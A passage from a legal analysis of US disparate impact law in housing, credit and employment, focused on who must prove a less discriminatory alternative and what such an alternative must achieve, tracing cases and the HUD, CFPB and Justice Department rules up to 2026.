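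Other circuits followed the employment cases and required the plaintiff to prove the alternative. In *Mountain Side Mobile Estates v. HUD* (10th Cir. 1995), a Colorado mobile home park allowed no more than three people per home, which excluded many families with children. HUD ruled against the park, but the Tenth Circuit reversed, accepting the owners' concerns about the sewer system and crowding. The Eighth Circuit set out the same rule in *Oti Kaga v. South Dakota Housing Development Authority* (2003), in which a Native American housing developer sued the state authority for refusing it funding.

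In *Graoch Associates #33 v. Louisville/Jefferson County Metro Human Relations Commission* (6th Cir. 2007), a landlord stopped accepting tenants who paid with federal rent vouchers. The Sixth Circuit said that a plaintiff could challenge such a decision but, if the landlord justified it, would have to prove either that the justification was a pretext or that an alternative would achieve the same ends with less impact. The local commission lost at an earlier step because it had too little evidence of a disparity.

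Since 1977, the Seventh Circuit had weighed several factors together, including the size of the discriminatory effect, any evidence of intent and the strength of the defendant's interest. It did not give either side a separate burden of proof on alternatives.

A plaintiff can sometimes meet the burden easily. In *Gallagher v. Magner* (8th Cir. 2010), landlords in St. Paul, Minnesota, said that the city's aggressive enforcement of its housing code was reducing the supply of low-cost homes, which Black tenants disproportionately rented. They proposed as an alternative a more cooperative program that the city had previously run. The Eighth Circuit held that this was enough to go to trial. Because the city already had experience with the program, the landlords did not have to invent a policy or guess how it might work. A plaintiff is in a much weaker position if nobody has tried the alternative.

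HUD drafted disparate impact regulations in 1994 and 1995 but abandoned them. Its administrative judges, who hear some housing complaints, were inconsistent about who had to prove the alternative.

### HUD's 2013 rule

HUD finally issued a rule in February 2013. The agency drew on housing decisions by the courts and its own judges, and on Title VII, as HUD (2026) recounts in a later proposal to remove it. The rule, at 24 C.F.R. § 100.500, set three burdens of proof:

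1. The plaintiff must prove that the practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve one or more of its "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests."
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice with a less discriminatory effect could serve those interests.

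These are burdens of persuasion, so the rule broadly matches Title VII after 1991. One difference that helps plaintiffs is that HUD did not require proof that the defendant had refused to adopt the alternative. A tenant can therefore first identify an alternative during a lawsuit without arguing about what counts as a refusal. HUD also declined to require that the alternative be "equally effective."

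Under paragraph (b) of the rule, a practice is legally justified if it is necessary to achieve a legitimate interest and no less discriminatory practice could serve that interest. This follows Sobeloff's idea in *Lorillard* that the absence of an alternative is part of the justification. But paragraph (c) divides the burden of proof between the parties and requires the plaintiff to prove that a less discriminatory practice could serve the interest. HUD therefore agreed with the older cases about what necessity means but disagreed about who must prove whether an alternative exists.

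HUD's main reason was that neither side should have to prove a negative. Under *Huntington*, a defendant has to show that no better practice exists. The rule instead requires the plaintiff to show that one does, which is logically easier because a single example is enough. HUD also wanted housing law to be consistent with employment law.

But a claim that is easy to prove in logic can still be hard to prove in court if the other side holds the evidence. Suppose a landlord rejects anyone with a credit score below 650, and this excludes Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants. A rejected applicant believes that two years of on-time rent payments would identify reliable tenants just as well. To prove it, she needs to know which of the landlord's past tenants fell behind, what their credit scores were and how they had paid their previous landlords. She has none of this information.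 The landlord may have most of it, but has no reason to look for an alternative that would help her.

HUD answered this objection by pointing to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. Discovery helps, but a plaintiff normally gets it only after surviving a motion to dismiss, and she then has to pay someone to analyze what she receives.

HUD's reason also leaves out a middle position. A court could require the plaintiff to name a specific alternative and give some evidence that it would work, and the defendant would then have to prove that it would not. The landlord would have to show only that rent history is a poor substitute for credit scores, not that no alternative exists. Its own records might settle that question.

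The middle position is open to reasonable objections. A plaintiff can suggest alternatives with little effort, and a landlord that had to disprove fifteen of them might settle a weak case to avoid the cost. The landlord also has less of an information advantage than it seems, because it knows how its tenants paid but has no payment records for the people it turned away, who are the ones an alternative would admit. If nobody has tried a policy, both sides may be guessing about its effects. HUD's allocation of the burden makes the most sense in those cases, and much less when the defendant could test the alternative on data it already has.

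### *Inclusive Communities*

The burden of proof decided the lower-court rulings in the case that went to the Supreme Court. The Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs distributes federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. The Inclusive Communities Project, a nonprofit that helps low-income families find homes in the Dallas area, said that the department approved too many projects in Black neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. From 1999 to 2008, the department approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units for non-elderly tenants in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white.

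In 2012 the trial judge assumed that the department's interests were legitimate, but required it to prove that no less discriminatory alternative would serve them. The department could not, so it lost. HUD issued its rule while the appeal was pending. The Fifth Circuit adopted the rule in 2014 and sent the case back because the judge had wrongly put the burden of proof about alternatives on the department.

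The department asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims and which burdens of proof should apply. The Court agreed to consider only the first question, and in June 2015 it ruled 5 to 4 that the Act allows such claims.

Justice Kennedy nevertheless addressed alternatives in a passage about keeping liability within constitutional limits. He wrote that before rejecting a business justification, "a court must determine that a plaintiff has shown" an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the defendant's legitimate needs. He took the description of the alternative from *Ricci*, the firefighters' case under Title VII.

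Strictly speaking, this did not settle who bears the burden, because the Court had refused to hear that question. Like the sentence in *Albemarle*, it is dictum. Taken literally, it also goes too far, because a court could not reject a landlord's worthless justification until the tenant proved an alternative. The second step would then serve almost no purpose. Courts have not read it that way. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (4th Cir. 2024), a Virginia park required every adult tenant to prove legal immigration status, which threatened many Latino families with eviction. The park said it feared prosecution for harboring people who were in the country illegally. The Fourth Circuit found that the policy did not realistically serve that interest and rejected the justification at the second step.

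In practice, the sentence has settled the narrower question of who must prove the alternative. The Second Circuit abandoned *Huntington*'s allocation of the burden in *MHANY Management v. County of Nassau* (2016), a rezoning dispute in the village of Garden City. It relied on HUD's rule and noted that the Supreme Court had implicitly accepted HUD's approach. The trial judge had required the village to disprove alternatives, so the Second Circuit told the judge to reconsider with the burden on the plaintiffs.

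The Inclusive Communities Project initially won its suit, when the defendant had to disprove alternatives. After the court corrected the burden and looked harder at the disparity, the trial judge dismissed the suit in 2016 because the plaintiff had not proved its case at the first step. The case therefore never reached the third step.

### The 2020 rule and its defense for predictions

HUD replaced the rule in September 2020, saying that *Inclusive Communities* required changes. The new version made all three steps harder for plaintiffs. A plaintiff first had to allege that the practice was "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary" to achieve any valid interest, usually before seeing the defendant's evidence. Other requirements included a significant adverse effect and a direct relation between the injury and the policy, according to Financial Services Perspectives, a law firm's blog.

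At the second step, the defendant only had to produce evidence that the practice advanced a valid interest. This was the *Wards Cove* approach, which Congress had overridden for employment. At the third step, the plaintiff had to prove that an alternative would serve the defendant's interest equally well, without materially greater costs or other material burdens. As a result, fewer plaintiffs could expect to win at the second step, and winning on an alternative was harder than in 2013.

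The rule also gave defendants a defense for policies that predict something, such as whether a borrower will default. HUD's 2019 draft had gone further and would have protected a defendant who showed that its model's inputs were not close substitutes for race or another protected trait, that a recognized outside company had produced the model, or that a neutral expert had validated it. After public comment, HUD replaced these three defenses with a single one based on outcomes.

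Under the final version, a lender could defend a model by showing that the outcome it predicted did not have a disparate impact. In HUD's loan example, if a model is too strict with Black applicants, those it approves should be unusually safe borrowers and default less often than white borrowers. If Black borrowers default as often or more often, the lender could argue that the model was not too strict.

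The reasoning is attractive, but average default rates can hide the problem. Suppose the lender approves 1,000 white applicants. Of these, 900 are very safe and default at a rate of 1%, and the other 100, who barely passed, default at 10%. It also approves 400 Black applicants, of whom 300 are very safe and default at 1%, while the 100 who barely passed default at 5%. The average rates are

white borrowers: (9 + 10) / 1,000 = 1.9%

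Black borrowers: (3 + 5) / 400 = 2.0%.

The model accepted white applicants with a default risk of up to 10%, but Black applicants only up to 5%, even though the nearly identical averages appear to give the lender a defense. A Black applicant with an 8% risk would have been rejected while white applicants with a higher risk were accepted. The averages hide this difference because they include people who were never close to the cutoff, which economists call the problem of infra-marginality. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff shows whether the lender held both groups to the same standard.

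The plaintiff could still defeat this defense by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would produce the same outcome without materially greater costs or burdens. The plaintiff, who did not have the model or the loan records, therefore again had to prove the hardest part of the case.

The 2020 rule never took effect, so the 2013 rule stayed in force. Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and another housing organization challenged the 2020 rule in federal court in Massachusetts, in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*. On October 25, 2020, the day before the rule was due to take effect, the judge postponed it nationwide. He thought the changes risked "effectively neutering" disparate impact liability and that HUD had probably not given adequate reasons for them. The ruling was preliminary, so no court finally decided whether the 2020 rule was lawful.

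In March 2023, under a new administration, HUD restored the 2013 text with minor changes. HUD maintained that *Inclusive Communities* had never required anything different.

### HUD's proposal to remove the rule

On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete § 100.500 and leave the subject to the courts. It based the proposal on Executive Order 14281 and *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide what statutes mean instead of deferring to agencies. HUD argued that its rule does little to make the law predictable if courts no longer defer to its reading of the Fair Housing Act.

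Under § 100.500, the plaintiff must prove that a particular practice caused the disparity, and the defendant can then justify the practice. The proposal would remove this rule, but its summary wrongly describes HUD's rules as presuming unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes varied between protected groups.

The January proposal was still pending on August 10, when HUD (2026) published a supplemental notice describing what it "would remove." The notice opened another 60 days of comments, but only on a separate change, the removal of disparate impact from HUD's rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI covers organizations that receive federal money, such as local housing authorities. Private plaintiffs have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so this change would mainly end HUD's own enforcement.

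HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the 2023 version formally remains in effect, although HUD no longer supports it.

If HUD does delete the rule, plaintiffs would still have the burden of proving the alternative almost everywhere. *Inclusive Communities* suggests that the burden is theirs, and most circuits now have their own precedents to that effect. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court said that it was not overturning earlier decisions merely because they had deferred to an agency, so *MHANY* remains precedent in the Second Circuit even if HUD deletes the rule it relied on.

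| Circuit | Main decision on the alternative | Who must prove it without HUD's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Second | *MHANY* (2016), replacing *Huntington* | Plaintiff |
| Third | *Rizzo* (1977) | Defendant first, then plaintiff; open to challenge after *Inclusive Communities* |
| Fourth | *Reyes* (2018, an earlier appeal) | Plaintiff |
| Fifth | *Inclusive Communities* (2014) | Plaintiff |
| Sixth | *Graoch* (2007) | Plaintiff |
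| Seventh | *Arlington Heights* (1977) | No fixed burden in the old balancing test; probably the plaintiff now |
| Eighth | *Oti Kaga* (2003) | Plaintiff |
| Ninth | *Southwest Fair Housing Council v. Maricopa* (2021) | Plaintiff |
| Tenth | *Mountain Side* (1995) | Plaintiff |

The First, Eleventh and District of Columbia Circuits have no equally clear precedent and would probably follow the Supreme Court's statement. The old argument is most likely to return in the Third Circuit. In *Mt. Holly Gardens Citizens in Action v. Township of Mount Holly* (2011), it applied *Rizzo* to a New Jersey township that was demolishing a mostly Black and Hispanic neighborhood. The court again required the township to show that no less discriminatory alternative existed before the residents had to offer one. The residents' expert thought the township could renovate the houses instead. The parties settled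 in 2013, shortly before the Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

Deleting the rule might matter more at the second step. HUD's text gives the defendant the burden of persuasion on necessity, but the Fair Housing Act does not, and in 1991 Congress overrode *Wards Cove* only for Title VII. A landlord could therefore argue that *Wards Cove* still governs housing and that defendants only have to produce evidence of a justification. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about the age discrimination statute in *Smith v. City of Jackson*. *Inclusive Communities* gives some support to both sides, saying that defendants need room to "state and explain" their interests, but also that they may keep a policy if they "can prove" it is necessary. If landlords won this argument, more cases would depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

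HUD says that the deletion would not "affect any rights or obligations." That is probably close to true for the third step in private lawsuits, but doubtful for the second. The rule also governs complaints that HUD investigates and brings before its own judges.

### The effects test in credit law

Credit law started from the employment cases. When Congress expanded the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that *Griggs* and *Albemarle* should guide courts in applying it, "especially with respect to the allocations of burdens of proof." The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) quotes this passage in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule by which it rejected disparate impact. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the Act's regulations at the time, relied on the committee's report when it added an "effects test" to Regulation B in 1977.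 That language stayed largely unchanged until 2026, according to *CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group.

Under the official commentary to Regulation B, a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative impact might be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate." Its example was a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit. The minimum might exclude more women and minority applicants, but a lender could probably keep it if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

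The commentary did not specify which party must prove whether less disparate means existed, but the better argument is that the borrower must. The Senate committee cited *Albemarle*, which leaves proof of an alternative to the plaintiff. A later version of the commentary also noted the burdens that Congress codified for employment cases in 1991, which place that proof on the plaintiff too. The borrower can respond that the practice is unlawful "unless" the need cannot be met another way, and that a party relying on an exception usually has to prove it.

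Federal agencies did not settle the question either. In April 1994 ten of them, including HUD, the Justice Department and the main bank regulators, issued a joint Policy Statement on Discrimination in Lending. They warned that a policy justified by business necessity might still be illegal if there was a less discriminatory alternative, but did not say who had to prove that one existed. In examination procedures issued at the end of the decade, the bank regulators told examiners to look for an alternative that was approximately as effective as the lender's policy. This set a stricter standard for the alternative and made examiners responsible for the first part of the search. A bank could not tell from the two documents whether it was supposed to look for alternatives itself, or what would happen in court if nobody had.

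Few credit cases get far enough for the burden of proving an alternative to matter. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co.* (1980), a white woman who lived in a mostly Black part of Atlanta applied for a gasoline credit card. Amoco scored applicants on 38 factors, including its past experience with customers in the same ZIP code, and rejected her. The federal trial court accepted that the effects test applied, but she lost because she could not prove that the ZIP code ratings excluded Black applicants disproportionately. She would have needed data on the race of Amoco's applicants, which Regulation B generally forbids lenders to collect except for mortgages. As a result, often neither side has the data to show a disparity, let alone to compare alternatives.

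### The CFPB's 2026 rule

The CFPB took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve in 2011. For some years its examiners pressed certain lenders to search for alternatives to their credit models. In November 2025 the bureau proposed to abandon disparate impact, and it received about 64,500 comments. According to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the bureau adopted the proposal unchanged in a rule published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21. The rule deletes the effects test and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability" (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). It also limits the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programs for disadvantaged groups.

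The Bureau argues mainly that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has looked for before allowing disparate impact claims. The Court has found such language in other statutes. Title VII, for example, forbids employers to classify workers in ways that "adversely affect" their status because of race. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on listed grounds. In the Bureau's view, a committee report cannot substitute for language that Congress left out of the law.

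*Inclusive Communities* suggests that the credit statute could cover disparate impact even though it doesn't mention effects. The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans also uses the word "discriminate" without mentioning effects, and the Supreme Court said it had read similar language to cover disparate impact in an earlier case about school funding. The Court considered history and purpose as well as text. But it has read Title VI, which forbids subjecting people to "discrimination," to reach only intentional discrimination. The credit statute could be read either way, though the 1976 Senate report is unusually direct evidence of what its drafters expected.

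The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. Lower courts have allowed them, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) points out. The article, written by lawyers for lending industry readers, predicts that lower courts will keep allowing the claims but that they will face "strong headwinds" in the Supreme Court. The lawyers suspect that the administration wanted litigation partly to bring the question before the Court.

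Since *Loper Bright*, the Bureau's opinion does not bind courts hearing borrowers' suits. But the Act protects a creditor that acts in good faith in conformity with an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that adopts a new credit model in late 2026 can argue that it relied on the Bureau's statement and owes nothing for any disparate impact the model has before a court rejects that statement. A borrower could reply that the rule only interprets the law and does not authorize any particular model. Until courts decide this, borrowers have less reason to pay to search for alternatives.

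Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, with the burden of proof divided into HUD's three steps for as long as § 100.500 remains. Borrowers with credit cards, car loans and most business loans have no such fallback in federal law.

Two groups of plaintiffs have sued to overturn the CFPB's rule. Two nonprofits and two fair lending consultancies filed the first suit in Washington on May 27, 2026, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names the consultancies as BLDS and SolasAI, which help lenders test for discrimination and stand to lose business if lenders stop testing. The plaintiffs say that the Bureau exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily, and that its acting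 director was not validly appointed. They did not ask the judge to block the rule while the case continues, and the written arguments will run into January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

The National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs jointly with the Legal Defense Fund, announced that they are challenging all three of the rule's main changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

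Victory in either case could restore the effects test without settling who must prove a less discriminatory alternative. The old commentary would return unchanged, and it does not say which party bears that burden. A court that reached the third step would still have to choose between the commentary's wording and its history to assign it.

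## What an alternative must achieve to count

In most courts the plaintiff has to prove the alternative, but neither Title VII nor the Fair Housing Act defines how good it must be. Judges have therefore required that it be available to the defendant, reduce the disparity, serve the defendant's purpose well enough and not cost too much. Plaintiffs who reach the third step often lose because they propose a plausible alternative without measuring its effects.

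### Whether the alternative is available

In 1998 Chicago promoted 251 police officers to sergeant, all of whom had passed a qualifying test. It chose 178 by their scores on a written exercise about situations sergeants face, and the other 73 on merit. For merit promotions, commanders nominated officers for qualities such as leadership, a board of senior police reviewed the nominations, and the superintendent made the final choice. The city limited these promotions to 30% of the total.

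In *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003), Black and Hispanic officers argued that the city should make a larger share of its promotions on merit, suggesting 35%, 40% or 50% to the trial judge and 70% on appeal. The Seventh Circuit warned that such a shifting proposal would ordinarily fail, because the employer must have a chance to adopt the alternative. It considered the idea anyway because the city had rejected any increase.

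*Brown v. City of Chicago* (1998), about promotions to lieutenant, is a rare win for plaintiffs at the third step. The trial judge found that the city's exam was valid, and that combining it with merit promotions would have been equally valid and less discriminatory. The city agreed on both points but argued that the combination was unavailable because a state court had barred it from promoting anyone on merit. The judge held that the alternative was available despite that order, and the city did not appeal the point. In *Bryant v. City of Chicago* (2000), the plaintiffs asked for more merit promotions than the judge had ordered, but the Seventh Circuit left the judgment unchanged.

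The best evidence that an alternative is practical may be that the employer later adopted it. But the trial judge in *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006) refused to consider how the city had promoted officers after 1997. He treated the newer process as a "subsequent remedial measure," a repair made after the harm. Courts often exclude evidence of these repairs so that defendants are not afraid to make them. Where a judge takes that view, plaintiffs have to use evidence from before the change to show that the alternative was available.

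In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), which plaintiffs could still win depended on when someone had proposed the alternative. From 1999 to 2006, Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs. Ten people who had tested positive for cocaine sued. Nine had lost a job or job offer, and the other had accepted an unpaid suspension and drug rehabilitation. They argued that the department should have followed up a positive hair test with a series of random urine tests, and punished only those who failed one.

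The plaintiffs' evidence that the department knew of this option was a June 3, 2003 affidavit by their own expert, Dr. Kidwell. The First Circuit held that a jury could find that the department refused the alternative by continuing with the hair test after it received the affidavit. Only the plaintiffs whom the department disciplined after receiving it could win. The court adopted this approach "by default," because both sides had relied on the Seventh Circuit's cases and neither had argued for another reading.

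### Whether it reduces the disparity

The Chicago officers seemed to have strong evidence on this point. The written exercise led to promotion for 9.8% of white officers, 3.4% of Black officers and 3.1% of Hispanic officers. Merit selection led to promotion for 2.9%, 3.0% and 2.7% respectively, almost no disparity. Black officers received 23 of the 73 merit promotions, but only 26 of the 178 based on the exercise. If the city had made half its promotions through merit selection and Black officers' share of each type had stayed the same, about 58 Black officers would have become sergeants instead of 49.

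The Seventh Circuit rejected this reasoning, saying that success at a lower level of merit promotion "merely predicts, but does not establish" success at a higher one. In *Brown*, by contrast, the city had already picked the officers it would promote on merit, so the judge knew the result.

This is a harsh standard for a policy that nobody has tried, since any evidence about it must be a prediction. The court had reason to doubt this prediction, because commanders would have had to nominate many more people, and their later choices might have differed from their first ones. The officers might have answered this doubt by studying the nominees the board had passed over, who were the most likely to gain from a higher limit.

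*Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016) concerned Boston's exams for promotion to sergeant. Multiple-choice questions made up 80% of the score, and a rating of education and experience made up the rest. In 2005 the city promoted 9 of 224 Black and Hispanic candidates and 57 of 401 others, so the first group's promotion rate was 28% of the second's. In 2008 it promoted 1 of 213 Black and Hispanic candidates and 25 of 291 others. The plaintiffs proposed adding interviews, performance reviews or an assessment center, where trained observers watch candidates work through realistic situations. The First Circuit accepted that such methods generally exclude fewer minority candidates than multiple-choice exams do.

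The plaintiffs still lost, mainly because of testimony by the city's expert, the psychologist James Outtz. He said that alternatives were unlikely to help much with so many candidates for so few jobs (504 for 26 openings in 2008). If an employer with five jobs and 5,000 applicants asked him to reduce the disparity, he testified, "I'm just going home." The plaintiffs' own expert agreed that the size of the disparity depends heavily on how many people the employer appoints.

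A simple model shows what he meant. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A cutoff that passes 50% of the higher-scoring group passes 31% of the other, for a ratio of 0.62. A cutoff that passes only 5% of the higher-scoring group passes 1.6% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.32. If a better exam halves the gap between the averages, the ratios rise to 0.80 and 0.58.

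Scarce openings therefore make a disparity larger and harder to eliminate, but in this model a better exam still reduces it considerably, and the third step requires only a reduction. The plaintiffs did not offer a calculation like this for any of their alternatives, so the record contained no rebuttal to Outtz. The city could also point to its 2002 exam, which included an assessment center but produced a ratio of 0.32, hardly better than in 2005.

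The First Circuit noted that the plaintiffs would also have needed a specific alternative later in the case. To collect back pay, each officer would have had to show that he or she would probably have been promoted under it.

A plaintiff can sometimes show that an alternative would reduce a disparity without new statistics. In the hair test case, about 1.3% of Black officers and 0.28% of white officers had tested positive, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Jones v. City of Boston*. The city argued that the plaintiffs needed a large study of the combined hair and urine tests. The First Circuit disagreed, using the example of an employer that hires by height. If the alternative were a coin toss, nobody would need a study to know that the hiring gap between men and women would shrink.

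The same logic applied to the urine tests if the jury believed the plaintiffs' experts. The experts testified that the hair test could mistake drugs in a person's surroundings for drugs the person had taken, and that it did so more often with Black people's hair. Both sides agreed that urine tests did not have this problem. Using them to clear people with false positives could then only reduce the number of Black officers the department punished.

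An alternative can admit more people from the disadvantaged group and still widen the disparity, if it helps the other group more. The Ninth Circuit noted this in *Hardie v. NCAA* (2017). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs US college sports, barred anyone with a felony conviction from coaching at the youth tournaments it certifies. Dominic Hardie, a Black basketball coach with a 2001 conviction for possessing cocaine, sued under Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers public accommodations. The court did not decide whether Title II allows disparate impact claims, because Hardie would have lost even if it does.

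Whether an alternative reduces the disparity can depend on the measure. For example, a hiring test might pass 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, while an easier test passes 90% and 65%. With 500 applicants in each group, 125 more Black applicants pass the easier test. The ratio of the pass rates improves from 0.67 to 0.72, but the gap grows from 20 to 25 percentage points. Black applicants fail the first test 1.5 times as often as white applicants, and the easier test 3.5 times as often. Title VII does not specify which of these measures counts.

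Hardie suggested that the NCAA judge applicants with convictions individually. His expert on hiring practices said this was fairer, and EEOC guidance then in force recommended it to employers. But nobody had estimated how many Black and white coaches would pass such a review, so the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea without considering how well it would protect young athletes.

### Whether it serves the defendant's purpose

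In *Allen*, the Seventh Circuit required the officers to show that the last person promoted on merit under their plan would be roughly as qualified as the lowest-scoring person promoted through the exercise. Both sides agreed that merit selection worked as well as the exercise when it supplied 30% of promotions. But raising that limit would replace the lowest scorers promoted through the exercise with people the merit process had not selected before, and the average quality of earlier merit promotions is weak evidence of how qualified those people would be.

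The court held that the officers had to show a link between their plan and job performance, rejecting their argument that they did not. It did not hold the city to the same standard. It accepted the 30% limit as a cautious judgment, although the head of the task force that proposed it had called it a "hit and miss" number, based on the success of a 20% limit for other ranks. Once the officers had conceded that the exercise was job related, the city had nothing left to prove, and gaps in the evidence counted against the officers.

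A second group of officers had failed the qualifying test and wanted merit promotions to be open to those who failed. They said the city could train commanders to judge job knowledge as well as leadership. They had no evidence that commanders could do this, and the court rejected the argument as a "bare assertion."

The plaintiffs in *Jones* did better because the police department already relied on the method they proposed, urine testing. Officers who failed the hair test could keep their jobs if they admitted drug use, served a 45-day suspension, went through rehabilitation and took random urine tests for three years. Supervisors could also order a urine test for anyone they reasonably suspected of drug use. A jury could infer that the department considered urine tests a reliable way to detect it.

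The details of the proposal also mattered. The trial judge had rejected an alternative that would have replaced the hair test with urine tests for everyone. A urine test detects cocaine for about two days, while a hair test can reveal use over as many as 90, so the change would have meant testing thousands of people often. The alternative that survived on appeal kept the hair test, which cleared more than 98% of those who took it. Only the few who tested positive would have gone on to random urine tests. If those tests continued for more than 90 days, they would confirm an equally long period without drugs.

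The First Circuit called this "a close enough call" for a jury and sent the case back. The trial judge, Douglas Woodlock, heard six days of evidence without a jury in the spring of 2018. Boston dropped the hair test in 2021. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports no decision from Woodlock on the alternative before the case went to mediation in 2023. That November the city paid $2.6 million to three officers and a cadet, according to *Victory! Multi-Million Dollar Settlement for Black Police Officers*, by Lawyers for Civil Rights, a nonprofit that represented them. The best-known recent success at the third step is a ruling that the plaintiffs had enough evidence for a trial, and no court decided whether their alternative was good enough.

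A defendant's past use of an alternative does not always help the plaintiff. Until 2011 the NCAA allowed people to coach if they had only a nonviolent felony conviction at least seven years old. Hardie, who had coached under that rule, proposed restoring it and pointed out that no safety incidents were documented while it was in force. A criminologist, Kiminori Nakamura, added that after about four years without another offense, people convicted of drug or property crimes are no more likely to be arrested than the general population.

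The Ninth Circuit found gaps in this evidence. Nakamura had not compared the coaches admitted under the old rule with those admitted under the new one. His general population included people with criminal records, and he accepted that someone with an old conviction might remain riskier than someone who had never been arrested. He also had no answer to the NCAA's concern that crimes such as sports bribery threaten the integrity of recruiting. The court held that even a small extra risk mattered when coaches worked with children, though it added that this would not be true of every job.

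The different results in *Jones* and *Hardie* make more sense in light of why each defendant had limited the method. Boston was still using urine tests and gave no good reason why they would not work for this group. The NCAA had tried the old rule, given it up, and explained why.

A plaintiff can also lose after proposing a test that other employers use. In *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2022), a woman proved that a fire department's physical test disadvantaged female applicants. The judge found the test job related and held that she had not met her burden on her proposed alternative, another physical test for firefighters.

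### What the alternative may cost

Courts generally treat cost as part of effectiveness. They rely on Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Watson*, where she wrote that "the cost or other burdens" of an alternative help show whether it would work equally well.

In *Lopez* Boston had spent $1.2 million on the assessment center in its 2002 exam, partly to bring in, house and train police officers from around the country as assessors. The First Circuit agreed that the city did not have to pay for this again without proof that it would reduce the disparity. In *Allen* more merit promotions would have nearly doubled the number of nominations to review. In *Hardie* the NCAA would have had to separate violent from nonviolent crimes under differing state laws, a burden the Ninth Circuit said weighed "slightly" in the NCAA's favor. In *Jones* a jury could find that the costs did not differ materially, since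 the city was already paying for years of urine tests for officers in rehabilitation.

The plaintiffs who lost had also failed to prove that their alternatives would work as well, reduce the disparity, or both, so cost alone did not decide any of the cases. The decisions therefore give little guidance on how much an employer must spend on an alternative proven to be just as valid and much less discriminatory.

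### How effective is effective enough

The standards differ mainly in how much worse than the current practice an alternative may be. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court said only that an alternative must "also serve" the employer's legitimate interest. The Uniform Guidelines call for a procedure that is "substantially equally valid," a phrase the Seventh Circuit used in *Allen*. The *Watson* plurality, and later the *Wards Cove* majority, required the alternative to be equally effective, taking cost into account.

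In May 2023 the EEOC used a softer phrase in guidance on hiring algorithms. It noted that developing such a tool may produce several "comparably effective" versions, and warned that an employer might be liable for not adopting a less discriminatory one. The EEOC did not define the phrase in the guidance, which it withdrew in early 2025.

HUD departed furthest from *Wards Cove* in 2013, when it refused to require that an alternative in housing cases be equally effective. It explained that this requirement came from a decision Congress had overridden for employment, and that the requirement suited housing even less because many housing practices are hard to quantify. HUD's rule requires the alternative to serve the defendant's interests but does not specify how well. New Jersey law also sets a lower standard than *Wards Cove*.

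These differences matter less when a plaintiff has no measurements, as in *Allen*, but they can decide a case in which both sides accept the numbers and the alternative is slightly worse or slightly more expensive.

### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

The strictest standard comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026, which requires an alternative to achieve the employer's goals "just as well," with no greater cost or other burden. When the opinion quotes Title VII's provision on employers that refuse an alternative, it adds the words "an equally effective" in square brackets because they are not in the statute.

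The phrase "just as well" comes from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court case about Louisiana's congressional districts. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids voting rules that have certain discriminatory results. The Court held, over three dissents, that Section 2 applies only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Challengers must offer an alternative map that meets all of the state's legitimate goals just as well as the map it adopted.

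The Office of Legal Counsel applies the same reasoning to employment. In its view, the Constitution does not allow the government to pressure employers into decisions based on race, so disparate impact liability can reach only practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. An employer that rejects an alternative with no disadvantages gives a court some reason to suspect its motives. If the alternative costs more or works less well, that is a more likely reason than discrimination for rejecting it.

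The Office concludes that a reasonable dispute about cost or effectiveness is enough to defeat the plaintiff. Otherwise, it argues, plaintiffs could use the third step to bring back the strict necessity test they had failed to win at the second.

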